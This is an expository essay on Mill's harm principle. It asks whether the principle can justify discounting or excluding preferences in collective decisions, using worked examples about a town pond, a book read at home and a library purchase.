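# Mill's Harm Principle: From Limits on Coercion to Limits on Which Preferences Count

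## Mill's harm principle and the counting of preferences

The harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859), allows a society to force its members to act against their will only in order to prevent harm to other people. A society that follows it may stop a man from beating his neighbour, but not from ruining his own health, and it may not make him go to church because everyone else thinks he should.

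Collective choice poses a different problem, because an election or a town survey has to turn many people's wants into one decision, and someone has to settle which wants count and how much. A seemingly natural extension of the harm principle would give less weight, or none, to wants whose satisfaction would hurt others. Whether a rule about force can support that extension depends on the rule's terms.

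### Force, pressure and persuasion

Mill's "one very simple principle" is that power may be "rightfully exercised" over a member of a civilised community "against his will" only "to prevent harm to others". A person's own good, physical or moral, is not reason enough. This rules out two kinds of reason for restricting liberty. The entry on Mill in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a restriction paternalistic if its purpose is to benefit the person whose liberty it limits, and moralistic if its purpose is to make that person behave morally.

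The principle binds society as a whole, not only its government. Mill meant it to limit both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion". He thought people could still be oppressed under rulers they had chosen, though many earlier advocates of liberty, who had feared kings, supposed otherwise. In a democracy each person is governed by all the rest, and the majority may want to oppress some of the people. It can do so through social pressure as well as law. Social tyranny usually carries milder penalties than political oppression, but it is harder to escape because it reaches much further into the details of life. Coercion here therefore means getting someone to act, or to refrain from acting, by force or threat, including organised social pressure.

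The principle protects adults in possession of their faculties. Mill excluded children and whole peoples he called barbarians. He thought despotism was legitimate for these peoples as long as it aimed at their improvement and achieved it.

Mill allows people to remonstrate with, reason with or entreat someone whose way of life they dislike, but not to compel him. When he restates the doctrine in his last chapter, he lists advice, instruction, persuasion and avoidance as acceptable responses, so a neighbour who disapproves of a drinker may lecture him or keep away.

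Saunders points out in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* that the principle limits society's reasons for interfering, and only indirectly limits the acts it may interfere with. In one of Mill's own examples, a man spends so extravagantly that he can no longer support his family. Society may punish him for breaching his duty to his family, but not for the extravagance. He would be equally to blame if he had put the same money into the most prudent investment and left his family just as poor.

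Harm to others does not always justify interference. Someone who succeeds in a competitive examination benefits from the disappointment of those who fail, but Mill thought society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Under his test, society first asks whether the conduct damages the interests of others. If it does not, the inquiry ends. If it does, society asks whether interfering would promote the general welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "weak sufficiency", meaning that harm to others is always a reason to regulate, but other reasons can outweigh it.

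Mill also let society compel people to help others, for example by giving evidence in court, taking a fair share in the common defence, or saving a life. These duties fit badly with a rule against harming, because a bystander who lets a child drown has not made the child worse off than if the bystander had been somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two versions of the principle. On the narrow version, society may restrict a person's liberty only to stop that person from harming others. On the broad version, it may do so to prevent harm to others from any source, and only this version easily explains the duty to rescue. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a paper on this dispute, finds several passages in which Mill would let society interfere with people who are not the immediate cause of a harm, such as those who instigate a crime that others carry out. The paper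 does not claim that these passages settle the dispute, and concedes that it is hard to find any reading that fits everything Mill wrote.

### Conduct that concerns only oneself

The harm principle protects self-regarding conduct, which Mill described as conduct that affects only the person himself, or that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". Saunders would reserve the term "self-regarding" for conduct that affects only the agent and treat consensual conduct as a separate part of the protected sphere, but one term is enough because the principle protects both in the same way.

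An obvious objection to Mill's principle is that hardly any act affects only the person who does it. James Fitzjames Stephen, an early critic whom Saunders quotes, compared separating self-regarding acts from others to separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. Mill anticipated the objection and granted most of it. A man who ruins himself grieves his relatives, may become a burden on them, and sets a bad example. Mill asked whether anyone in particular suffers definite damage, or a definite risk of it, or whether the man breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. Where the complaint is only that society would be better off if a citizen took more care of himself, Mill called the injury "constructive" and thought society could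 bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

J. C. Rees tried to draw the line more sharply by proposing that self-regarding conduct may affect other people so long as it does not affect their *interests*. Almost anything may affect an unusually sensitive person, but whether it damages his interests does not depend on his sensitivity. C. L. Ten's *Mill on Liberty* (1980; excerpted on The Victorian Web as *The Traditional Interpretation*) credits Rees with showing that Mill must have been distinguishing between kinds of effects, but finds two faults. First, Mill uses "interests", "effects" and "concerns" interchangeably. Second, Rees took interests to depend on what a society recognises as interests, which would let the majority that Mill was trying to restrain set the boundary of liberty. The second fault looks avoidable, since Saunders sees no reason why an interest must be socially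 recognised. In the usable version of Rees's idea, self-regarding conduct either affects no one else's interests or affects others only with their consent.

Saunders would go further and drop the boundary altogether. He argues that Mill should have said that society may interfere only to prevent harm to which the sufferer has not consented. This version is simpler, but it makes the principle depend entirely on what counts as harm.

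### What counts as harm

Mill never defined "harm", but he wrote that each member of society must refrain from injuring certain interests of others that "ought to be considered as rights". Many readers build their account of harm on that phrase. On this reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, an act is a harm when it sets back an important interest in which someone has a right. Theft is therefore a harm, but beating someone to a place in a competitive examination is not, since the loser had a right to a fair chance, not to the place.

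The rival reading takes harm to be a bad effect on others, whether or not it violates a right. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues for a version of this reading from the same passages. The phrase about rights is only the first item in a list of what society may demand. Soon after it, Mill allows public opinion, though not the law, to punish acts that hurt others without violating their rights. He counted such punishment as coercion, so these hurts must be harms that can justify it. Mill also used the examination to show that harm does not always justify interference, and the example works only if losing is a harm. This last argument seems the hardest to answer, although the encyclopedia cites the same page for the opposite conclusion.

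The philosopher R. M. Hare held that to harm someone is to frustrate any desire of his. Ten points out in *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, on the Victorian Web, that on this view a Jew who goes about his daily business harms the Nazi who wants him dead. Mill cannot have meant this, because he protected conduct that others think "foolish, perverse, or wrong" and did not count their unmet wish to stop it as even a small harm. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, argues more generally that the principle protects too little liberty if any negative effect may count as harm, and he doubts that any definition of harm in terms of welfare will fix this.

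Requiring objective damage does not help much either. Melina Constantine Bell has argued that bigoted insults are harmful because they contribute to outcomes such as health problems. *Bigoted Insults, Harm, and the Intentional Infliction of Pain*, a reply to Bell, answers that people with illiberal dispositions may react so intensely to acceptable behaviour that their health suffers too. McLeod, who calls the difficulty a "scope problem", tries to separate harms from mere negative effects by asking whether conduct affects people's needs or only their attitudes.

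The rights reading avoids these results, but it cannot identify any harm without an account of which interests ought to be rights, and Mill's own account in turn depends on utility. The choice of reading also matters for anyone who hopes to sort preferences by harm. If every frustrated desire is a harm, the test cannot separate harmful preferences from harmless ones, since in any disagreement each option leaves somebody's desire unmet.

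### Adding up preferences

Aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. The most familiar is majority voting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as plausible and yet open to some surprising problems. A vote records only which option each person prefers. Other procedures also use how strongly they prefer it. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived one of these from a set of ethical postulates: the welfare of society is a weighted sum of the utilities of its members, where a utility is a number for how strongly a person favours an outcome. For an option *x*,

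W(*x*) = w₁u₁(*x*) + w₂u₂(*x*) + … + wₙuₙ(*x*)

Here each *u* is one person's utility, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much a preference of a given strength adds to the case for an option. Mill gave his view of the weights in *Utilitarianism*, where he endorsed Jeremy Bentham's dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

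Suppose three people must decide whether the town pond should open on Sundays. Ada wants to swim. Ben lives beside the pond and would like one quiet day. Cora lives across town and never goes near the water, but thinks it is wrong for anyone to swim on a Sunday. The numbers measure the strength of each preference on a scale comparable between people.

| | Open on Sundays | Closed on Sundays |
|---|---|---|
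| Ada | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 |
| Cora | 0 | 6 |
| **Total if Cora's preference has weight 1** | 6 | 8 |
| **Total if it has weight ½** | 6 | 5 |
| **Total if it has weight 0** | 6 | 2 |

If Cora's preference counts at full weight, the pond closes by 8 to 6. At half weight the pond opens by 6 to 5, and at zero it opens by a wider margin. The totals are equal at a weight of two thirds, so reducing the weight only to three quarters would leave the pond closed. The method of aggregation also matters. In a simple majority vote, Ben and Cora beat Ada by two to one, however strongly Ada feels, and removing Cora's vote leaves a tie.

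Discounting a preference means giving it less weight than others of equal strength, and excluding it means giving it no weight. A preference filter is a rule that decides which preferences to discount or exclude before they are added up. Adding up preferences does not itself provide such a rule. Harsanyi found that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information about individuals is available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that discussions of aggregation often confuse different things called preferences. Cora's 6 is unclear in this way, since it may reflect a moral judgement more than anything she wants in her own life.

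The pond raises both questions that the harm principle might have to answer. If the town closes it and fines anyone who swims, it forces Ada to stay out of the water, so Mill's question of when we may force someone applies. If the town halves Cora's 6, it doesn't force her to do anything. She can still stay away on Sundays and try to persuade Ada to do the same. She can complain only about the count, where the question is whose wants go into the sum, and at what weight. People are tempted to let the harm principle settle this too because Mill already placed a test of harm before a calculation of welfare, which is where a preference filter would go. Mill's interpreters make the two questions seem even closer. Ten, explaining why society may not suppress conduct that merely offends the majority, writes that the offence "carries no weight".

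## Three ways to turn the harm principle into a rule about preferences

A town that resolved to "apply the harm principle to preferences" would not yet know what to do. Mill's principle limits the use of force, while a preference filter sets a number in a sum. At least three rules could carry the idea over:

- The protective rule: the town may exclude a preference only if satisfying it would harm others.
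- The exclusionary rule: the town must exclude a preference whenever satisfying it would harm others.
- The meddling rule: the town must give no weight to a preference about another person's self-regarding conduct.

The protective rule prevents preferences from being excluded, while the exclusionary rule excludes them. The meddling rule sorts preferences by what they are about, without mentioning harm. A sensible protective rule would also prevent discounting, because a town that may not reduce a preference's weight to zero could otherwise reduce it to a hundredth and get the same result.

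### From "only if" to "whenever"

Mill's principle states a necessary condition for justified coercion. Preventing harm to others is the "only purpose" for which society may coerce someone, but it does not follow that coercion is right wherever there is harm to prevent.

The protective rule keeps this form but replaces coercion with exclusion. The exclusionary rule changes the form in two ways. It makes harm a sufficient reason to exclude a preference, and it makes exclusion a duty rather than a permission. Mill warned against the first change at the start of his last chapter. He wrote that damage to the interests of others can "alone justify" interference, but that nobody should suppose "that therefore it always does".

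Mill used trade as one of his examples. Selling goods to the public affects other people's interests, so he placed it within society's jurisdiction, and governments had once fixed prices and regulated manufacture on that ground. He still wanted them to leave sellers alone, because he thought free competition did more for the price and quality of goods. The exclusionary rule omits this second step of asking whether society's interference would do any good.

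The exclusionary rule can also discard information that a collective choice needs. Suppose two candidates want the same post, one with a preference of strength 7 and the other with a preference of strength 4. If losing the post is a harm, then satisfying either candidate would harm the other, so the rule excludes both preferences and each candidate's total is 0. A defender of the rule can reply that the loser had no right to the post and so suffers no harm, but then the theory of rights alone determines which preferences count.

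The legal philosopher James Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), argues that no plausible harm principle makes harm sufficient to justify coercion. Coercive laws must also be public and clear, respect basic rights, and come from lawmakers with legitimate authority. A preference filter should probably meet similar conditions. If a town waited until after a vote to announce whose preferences it had excluded, residents could reasonably object, even if every excluded preference was harmful.

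### A book read at home

A reader wants to read a book at home, with strength 5. Two neighbours want the reader stopped, with strength 3 each. They will not see or hear the reading, and it costs them nothing except their peace of mind. (The economist Amartya Sen built a theorem about liberty on a similar quarrel over a book.)

If every preference has full weight, the reader loses 6 to 5. This result is awkward for Mill, who was a utilitarian. Pomona College's class handout *Mill's Harm Principle* (2012) rewrites his principle as one might expect a utilitarian to put it, so that society may use power only "to produce the greatest amount of happiness on the whole". If the numbers measure happiness, the rewritten principle lets society stop the reader.

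The meddling rule sets both neighbours' preferences to zero, so the reader wins 5 to 0. Adding more neighbours would not change the result, even though the preferences of twenty neighbours would total 60 in an unfiltered sum.

Under the other two rules, the result depends on whether losing a liberty is a harm, since satisfying the neighbours means taking the book away from the reader. If it is, the exclusionary rule excludes both neighbours' preferences and the reader wins 5 to 0. The protective rule then allows the town to exclude those preferences but does not require it to, so the reader loses if the town counts both and wins otherwise.

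If losing a liberty is not a harm, the exclusionary rule gives no reason to exclude the neighbours' preferences, and the protective rule forbids excluding them. The reader then loses by 6 to 5 under both rules. This result is odd for the protective rule, which follows Mill's wording most closely but here requires full weight for a demand for the kind of interference he opposed.

There is good evidence that Mill would have called the reader's loss a harm. He defined freedom as pursuing one's own good in one's own way, so long as one does not try to "deprive others of theirs". If the reader has a right to read at home, the main interpretations of harm also agree that stopping the reader is a harm. It is a harm on the rights-based interpretation, and *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, which rejects that interpretation, still holds that violating a right is sufficient for harm.

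The condition about rights is essential because the rules would fail if every restraint were a harm in the relevant sense, even though Mill wrote that "all restraint, qua restraint, is an evil". A man who wants to beat his neighbour loses a liberty when someone holds him back. The neighbour's wish not to be beaten would then be harmful, and the exclusionary rule would exclude it along with the man's. So the rules need a list of protected liberties from another source. Tahzib argues in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* that the principle does not itself explain people's rights and duties, but is shorthand for a systematic theory that does.

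Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, define harm in terms of a person's prospects in life instead of starting from rights. As Edwards describes this view, an event harms someone only if it reduces those prospects, typically by removing valuable opportunities. An airport search is therefore usually an indignity but not a harm. Taking away a student's only textbook is probably a harm on this view, but taking a thriller from someone who picked it up out of idle curiosity may not be, even though Mill's principle protects both readers equally.

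### A book bought by the library

A town that follows Mill's original principle does not need a filter on preferences in the home case, because the principle already forbids it to stop the reader, however the preferences add up. A filter adds something to the principle only where the decision coerces nobody.

Suppose the same three people share a library and must decide whether it buys the book. If the library declines, the reader can still buy a copy or borrow one elsewhere. Their preferences are as strong as before. The purchase fails by 6 to 5 if the library adds up the strengths of those preferences, and by two votes to one if it holds a ballot.

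The reader loses no liberty, so the neighbours' preferences are harmful only if going without the library's copy is a harm. Edwards sets out three baselines, or situations with which to compare the reader's position:

- With the moment before the decision as the baseline, the reader had no library copy then and has none now, so there is no harm.
- With what would otherwise have happened as the baseline, there is a harm, because the library would have bought the book if the neighbours had not objected.
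- With what the reader is entitled to as the baseline, the answer depends on what the library owes its members.

The problem with the two candidates returns under the second baseline. If the neighbours want the money spent on a gardening manual, buying the reader's book harms them in the same sense, and the exclusionary rule excludes everyone's preferences.

Under the meddling rule, the outcome depends on why the neighbours oppose the purchase, because reading is self-regarding but spending shared money is not. If both oppose it because they do not want the reader to read the book, the library ignores their preferences and buys it, 5 to 0. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such preferences external, meaning that they are about what other people get or do. If both would rather have the gardening manual, the library counts their preferences in full and does not buy the book, 6 to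 5. If there is one neighbour of each kind, the library buys the book, 5 to 3. Ballot papers do not record voters' reasons, so a library using this rule would have to find them out or guess.

The table gives the reader's total first. It assumes that the town excludes nothing unless a rule requires or allows it.

| Rule | Home, if losing the liberty is a harm | Home, if it is not | Library, if missing the book is not a harm |
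|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 5–0, 5–3 or 5–6, as the town chooses | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Exclusionary | 5–0 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Meddling | 5–0 | 5–0 | 5–0, 5–3 or 5–6, depending on the neighbours' reasons |

### Limits on acts and limits on reasons

The meddling rule is awkward to apply because it requires asking about people's reasons, but this is also why it looks like Mill's principle. A principle can protect liberty by ruling out certain acts or by ruling out certain reasons for acting. Mill's principle mainly limits reasons, as his discussion of taxes on alcohol shows. Mill thought that a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree, and is justified only if prohibition would be. But he also thought that a state that needs revenue has to tax something, and may tax drink up to the point that raises the most money. The drinker might pay the same price under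 either tax, so whether the tax is justified can depend on the state's reason for imposing it.

Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, also finds in Mill a limit on acts. On Riley's reading, society may never completely ban a type of expression that a person can consume without direct and immediate harm to others. This rule would protect the reader at home, whatever reason the town gave for a ban.

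Edwards separates constraints, which permit coercion only if some condition about harm holds, from permissive principles, which may permit coercion even if that condition doesn't hold. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held a permissive principle. He thought that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, but that preventing serious offence can be a good reason too. Edwards then distinguishes three things that the condition might be about, each of which has a counterpart for preferences.

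| Type of principle | Condition on coercion | Counterpart for preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Coercion will probably prevent harm | Excluding the preference will probably prevent harm |
| Act-centred | The conduct is harmful | Satisfying the preference would be harmful |
| Purposive | Those who coerce aim to prevent harm | Those who exclude the preference aim to prevent harm |

An exclusion can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose a man's preference for burning rubbish beside a school has strength 4, and the parents' opposition adds up to 90. The town excludes his preference because its officials dislike his religion. Satisfying the preference would be harmful, so the exclusion meets the act-centred condition. It fails the purposive condition because the officials were not trying to prevent harm. It also fails the instrumental condition because the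 parents' opposition would have outweighed his preference anyway.

Edwards classes Mill's principle as a purposive constraint because of the phrase "only purpose". The protective rule is also a constraint, but it is act-centred and would permit the officials' bigotry. A rule closer to Mill's would allow exclusion only for the purpose of preventing harm. However, Edwards's classification may be slightly too simple, because in the same paragraph Mill requires that the conduct itself be likely to produce "evil to some one else", which is an act-centred condition.

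The exclusionary rule does not fit this scheme, because every principle in it concerns when coercion is permissible and none makes coercion a duty. Edwards argues more directly against the rule that having a good purpose in prohibiting something does not by itself create a reason to prohibit it. In Mill's principle, therefore, the purpose of preventing harm only removes an objection to coercion, and the reasons for coercion have to come from elsewhere. If the same holds for preferences, showing that a preference is harmful removes an objection to excluding it but does not by itself give a reason to exclude it.

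T. M. Scanlon took the idea of limiting reasons further in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). Under his "Millian principle", two kinds of harm that would not have happened without someone's speech may never help to justify a legal restriction on that speech. One is the harm people suffer in coming to hold false beliefs. The other is the harm that results when speech convinces people that a harmful act is worth doing and they go on to do it. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the law may punish a speaker who threatens people, rewards them or gives them new means of acting, but not one who persuades them. A pamphlet that argues for burglary and one that prints the code to a shop's alarm might lead to the same burglary, but the state may cite the burglary as a reason for suppressing the pamphlet only in the second case.

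Scanlon did not deny that the first burglary is a harm or that the pamphlet helped cause it, but he held that the state may not use that harm in this particular argument. Similarly, under the meddling rule, the neighbours' distress may be real, but it cannot count as a reason to stop the reader. If a neighbour wants the reader stopped for fear that the lamp will set the street on fire, that preference does count, because reading by a dangerous lamp is not self-regarding.

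Edwards discusses an example from Hamish Stewart in which people are so traumatised by the thought of others drinking carrot juice that they can no longer pursue their own projects. If the book affected the neighbours in this way, reading it would harm them, so the protective rule would allow the town to exclude the reader's preference and the exclusionary rule would require it. The meddling rule may also fail to protect the reader, because conduct that damages the neighbours' lives no longer seems self-regarding. A rule built on Scanlon's model would still protect the reader, because under it the harm could be real and still not count. Edwards considers leaving such cases to a separate principle, such as one that allows bans only on wrongful conduct, but objects that the harm principle would then seem to play no part in limiting the law. He instead adds two conditions to the harm principle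 itself: no other way of preventing the harm may be morally better, all things considered, and the harm the ban does must not be disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

### Which rule has the best claim to be Mill's

The protective rule can draw on what Mill wrote about voting. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he argued that it is a "personal injustice" to deny a person the ordinary privilege of having his voice counted, "unless for the prevention of greater evils". This looks like the harm principle applied to counting, but the passage is about affairs in which the person "has the same interest as other people". That description fits the library well but not the reader's evening at home, in which Mill thought other people's interest was usually trifling.

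Mill's actual exclusions from the vote also fit the rule badly. He would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write or do simple arithmetic, and to anyone who had received parish relief in the previous five years or so. None of these tests depends on what a voter wants. Mill also thought that everyone with a direct interest had a claim to a voice, but he treated whether those voices should be equal as a separate question, and wanted each opinion counted "at its worth". This allows opinions to be discounted on grounds of competence that have nothing to do with harm.

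The case for the exclusionary rule starts from Mill's view that a vote is "power over others, over the whole community". In *On Liberty* he wrote that the state is "bound to maintain a vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over another. The harm principle itself imposes no such duty. If counting a preference gives its holder power over other people, and the state must control such power, then perhaps the state must not count preferences that would harm others.

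The argument does not establish that some preferences should be ignored. Mill applied this duty to the power of husbands over wives and of parents over children. He proposed equal rights for wives and compulsory education for children, but he did not propose ignoring what husbands and parents wanted. A town can likewise control voters' power by limiting what a vote may decide, while still counting every vote.

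The meddling rule best fits the home case. Mill wrote that where conduct affects nobody else's interests, there is "no room for entertaining" the question of whether interference would promote the general welfare. He therefore never weighs the neighbours' preferences, and the meddling rule gets the same result by giving those preferences no weight in the sum. It also gives the right answer without first settling whether losing a liberty is a harm, although it still needs an account of self-regarding conduct.

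The harm principle gives the meddling rule less support in the library case. Mill held that the neighbours' dislike cannot justify force, but he left them free to act on it in other ways, such as avoiding the reader or arguing against the book. The meddling rule excludes that dislike from every sum, including sums that settle only how to spend shared money. At the end of *On Liberty*, Mill discussed whether government should help people, and remarked that such questions "do not, in strictness, belong" to the book's subject, because they are not about restraining anyone. Someone who wants the library to ignore the neighbours' dislike therefore needs an argument that the harm principle does not provide.

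## What Mill says about other people's likings and dislikings

The harm principle takes up only part of *On Liberty*. Elsewhere in the book, Mill discusses where disapproval comes from, how easily people mistake it for a moral standard, and how it compares with the feelings of the person being disapproved of. If he had a view on how much other people's dislike should count, it is probably in these passages.

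### Disapproval as a law and as a preference

In his first chapter, Mill complains that even enlightened reformers had asked what society ought to like instead of whether its "likings or dislikings should be a law to individuals". They hoped to replace crude tastes with better ones, and so they accepted that the dominant group could impose its tastes on others. In *Mill on Liberty*, Ten (1980) reads the whole essay as a protest against using such feelings to justify interfering with people.

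Mill thinks most people judge conduct by a feeling that everyone should act as they would like, though nobody admits this to himself. He says an opinion about conduct that has no reasons behind it "can only count as one person's preference". He meant to belittle such opinions, but a sum of preferences is made up of exactly such opinions. Cora, who thinks it wrong for anyone to swim in the town pond on a Sunday, may have no reason to give Ada. Her opinion would then have no claim to bind Ada, judging by this passage alone, but it would still count in the town's total with a strength of 6.

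In the fourth chapter, Mill says that majorities judge fairly well about conduct that affects other people, because each voter only has to judge his own interests. They are as likely to be wrong as right about self-regarding conduct. Public opinion then means, at best, what some people think is good for others, and often the public ignores the pleasure or convenience of the people it censures, "considering only their own preference". A complete utilitarian sum would answer this complaint about leaving people out by counting Ada's pleasure, but it would still count Cora's displeasure.

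Mill imagines a country whose Muslim majority forbids anyone to eat pork. He grants that the majority's disgust is real and that they sincerely believe God forbids the practice. He also grants that the ban is not religious persecution, since no religion makes eating pork a duty. He concludes that the only tenable objection is that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. He does not weigh the pleasure of eating pork against the disgust, as a utilitarian normally would.

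### The thief and the purse

Mill comes closest to comparing the weight of different people's feelings in his reply to a religious bigot. When accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, the bigot retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill answers that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who takes offence at it, any more than between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. He adds that people's tastes belong to them just as their opinions and purses do.

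The argument seems to run as follows:

1. A thief's desire to take a purse does not have the same standing as the owner's desire to keep it.
2. The difference comes from ownership and not from the strength of the two desires.
3. A person's opinions and tastes are his own in the same way as his purse.
4. Therefore, offence at someone's opinions or tastes does not have the same standing as that person's own feeling for them.

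Mill does not state premise 2, but his argument depends on it. A hungry thief may want the purse far more than its rich owner does, but Mill does not compare the strength of their desires.

A strict utilitarian cannot accept premise 1 as a claim about weight. The thief's enjoyment of the money is a pleasure like any other. When utilitarians argue against theft, they usually count that pleasure in full and conclude that the owner's loss and everyone's insecurity outweigh it.

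The bigot would object to premise 3. He believes that his neighbour's worship concerns God and the whole community, so calling it the neighbour's own affair assumes the liberty he disputes. Likewise, if two people both claim a purse, it does not help to tell them that a thief's desire has lower standing, because nobody knows which of them is the thief until they know who owns the purse. The analogy is therefore circular as a proof that people have a right to their opinions.

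The comparison is also weak because the owner of the purse can appeal to a kind of rule that every society needs, including the thief's, while a heretic in an intolerant country cannot. In the chapter on harm that The Victorian Web reproduces, Ten connects Mill's idea of harm with the rules a society needs to survive. He takes these from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who lists limits on violence, some rules of property, and some rule that makes promises binding. Protection for heretics is not among them, and many societies have punished heresy for centuries without collapsing.

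Mill may have meant the analogy only to illustrate what follows once people have a right to their opinions, rather than as a proof. He argues for that right in other ways, including an appeal to consistency. At the time, Spanish law allowed only Roman Catholic public worship, because most Spaniards thought other kinds impious. Mill asks how Protestants can condemn this law if they would suppress whatever they find scandalous. Unless they adopt "the logic of persecutors" and say that they may persecute because they are right, they must not claim a power that they would resent in others.

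This argument does not assume that anyone owns his opinions. It will not persuade a believer who thinks the truth of his religion is a relevant difference, or one who would accept suppression if his own side lost. It is also too weak to justify a preference filter, because a Protestant could consistently let every Catholic's dislike count in a sum as long as his own dislike counted equally.

Even if the right is secure, "no parity" does not settle how much weight other people's dislikings get, since half weight or nine tenths would also fall short of parity. Mill's treatment of harm suggests that the weight is zero, because he did not regard mere disapproval as even a small harm. Ten applies this to conduct that does affect other people, such as selling pornography. If the evidence that pornography causes crime is too weak to justify a ban, its opponents may not add their repugnance to the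 case. This exclusion covers more conduct than the meddling rule does, because selling pornography is not self-regarding, but it applies only to decisions about whether to interfere.

### Why a utilitarian has trouble ignoring the pain

Mill called utility "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions". If utility means pleasure and the absence of pain, the distress of people who disapprove of an action counts against it. Scholars call the resulting difficulty the absolutism problem. Mill judged rules by their consequences for happiness, yet he defended a rule about liberty that allows no exceptions among competent adults in civilised societies.

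Ten quotes an illustration from the philosopher John Rawls in which a majority abhors certain religious or sexual practices so intensely that the mere thought of them going on in private makes them angry. A utilitarian who wants to protect these practices must show that freedom still produces the better balance in the long run, and may not succeed.

James Fitzjames Stephen, the critic who mocked the idea of self-regarding acts, thought, unlike Mill, that society could punish gross vice if an overwhelming majority condemned it, partly because punishment satisfies a healthy hatred. He followed Jeremy Bentham, who held that even the pleasures of malevolence, meaning pleasure at the suffering of someone one hates, are good in themselves. Ten regards Stephen as a more consistent utilitarian than Mill. Mill listed malice, envy and pleasure in other people's humiliation among the moral vices, but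 he was condemning the character of people who have these feelings. Harsanyi later excluded such pleasures from the sum of utility, which Mill did not do.

Some utilitarians count every pain but use the sum to choose a rule instead of deciding each case. According to Rolf Sartorius, this would favour an absolute rule when most acts of a certain kind do more harm than good, a few do more good, and nobody can reliably tell which are which. If interference with self-regarding conduct is like this, people who never interfere will do better than people who try to spot the exceptions. R. M. Hare similarly distinguished everyday principles, which people absorb so deeply that breaking them feels repugnant, from the utilitarian reasoning they use in calmer moments to select those principles.

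Ten replies that whoever chooses the rule must still count the bigots' distress, which Mill refused to do. Where prejudice is strong and widespread, the calculation might favour a less liberal rule. Against the version based on Hare, Ten adds that Mill feared beliefs that harden into dogma, and so would not have wanted people to hold a principle so rigidly that they forget the reasons for it.

### Pain that depends on a moral belief

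Richard Wollheim looked for a utilitarian reason to leave the distress out altogether. According to Ten, his main argument was that utilitarians must calculate utility as if nobody had yet adopted any moral attitudes. Suppose an act gives its agent 5 units of pleasure and affects nobody else. Three people then come to believe that it is wrong, and each suffers 2 units of distress at the thought of it. If their distress counts, the act does more harm than good, by 6 to 5. Wollheim thought it absurd that an act could become wrong because people believed it was wrong, and become right again if they changed their minds.

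Ten finds two gaps in the argument. First, most people distressed by self-regarding conduct are not utilitarians. A strict Sabbatarian thinks Sunday entertainments are wrong because they break God's law, not because they upset him. His distress already exists when the utilitarian begins the calculation, so it must be weighed with the other facts. Second, a ban on an act has different consequences from the act itself. Even if distress cannot make Sunday swimming wrong, a ban might still relieve it, and a utilitarian considering the ban has to count that relief.

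Wollheim also draws an odd line by ignoring distress that depends on a moral belief but counting immediate disgust. Ten points out that this would count the revulsion of someone who could give no reason for it, but not the distress of someone with a carefully argued moral objection. Cora's 6 would be left out of the sum if it came from her religion, but included if the sight of swimmers made her feel sick. Mill wanted to exclude both kinds of distress as reasons for interference.

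Wollheim gave another reason for treating the distress as irrelevant. He took Mill to mean that a belief without utilitarian reasons is only a preference, and that a preference concerns only one's own conduct, so other people's conduct cannot frustrate it. On this view, a man distressed by other men's homosexuality has mistaken the source of his pain, which probably lies in his own desires and fears. Ten replies by citing Mill's notes to a book by his father, where Mill wrote of simple distaste for things "in the conduct of another" and gave tobacco smoking as an example. Mill clearly thought that people could have preferences about what others do.

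Ted Honderich tried to exclude disapproval by appealing to interests. On his account, as Ten describes it, self-regarding conduct does not violate what ought to be other people's interests, and the principle of utility determines what those interests ought to be. This takes the decision away from the majority, unlike Rees's proposal that interests depend on social recognition. But it makes the liberty principle largely redundant, because one could apply the principle of utility directly. Honderich acknowledged such difficulties. The problem of distress also returns, because anyone using the principle of utility to decide whether people ought to have an interest in avoiding distress must either count that distress or ignore it.

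### Distress as a benefit, and the question of who decides

Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that Mill would have welcomed the distress people feel when others live by different values. Mill thought that moral confrontation helps a society progress by shattering complacency. The distress is part of that confrontation, so it is a good sign and not a harm that society ought to prevent. Waldron thinks this conflicts with Mill's utilitarianism only if one understands utilitarianism as a crude kind of hedonism.

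This reading fits Mill's enthusiasm for argument better than it fits his pork example, where he doesn't suggest that the majority will learn anything from its disgust. Some people respond to a challenge by thinking harder, and others by hating the challenger more. If Waldron is right, it is also wrong to give distress zero weight, because its long-term benefits count on the reader's side, although nothing in the argument shows how large they are. Since these benefits come from encountering the disliked conduct, they are a reason not to shield the neighbours from it, but they do not show that the neighbours' wishes deserve less weight in a decision about something else.

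*The absolutism problem in On Liberty* (Turner 2013) rejects four other solutions and proposes what Turner calls the competence view. On this view, Mill wanted to give each decision to whoever was most likely to make it well. An adult knows more about his own circumstances than other people do and cares more about his own good, so the decision about that good should always be his. He may choose badly, but it would be irrational to hand the decision in advance to someone less competent. *The Arguments of On Liberty* (Turner 2020) finds the same thought behind the élitist parts of Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government*. Turner adds that Mill might have relaxed his opposition to paternalism if he had known modern psychology and behavioural economics.

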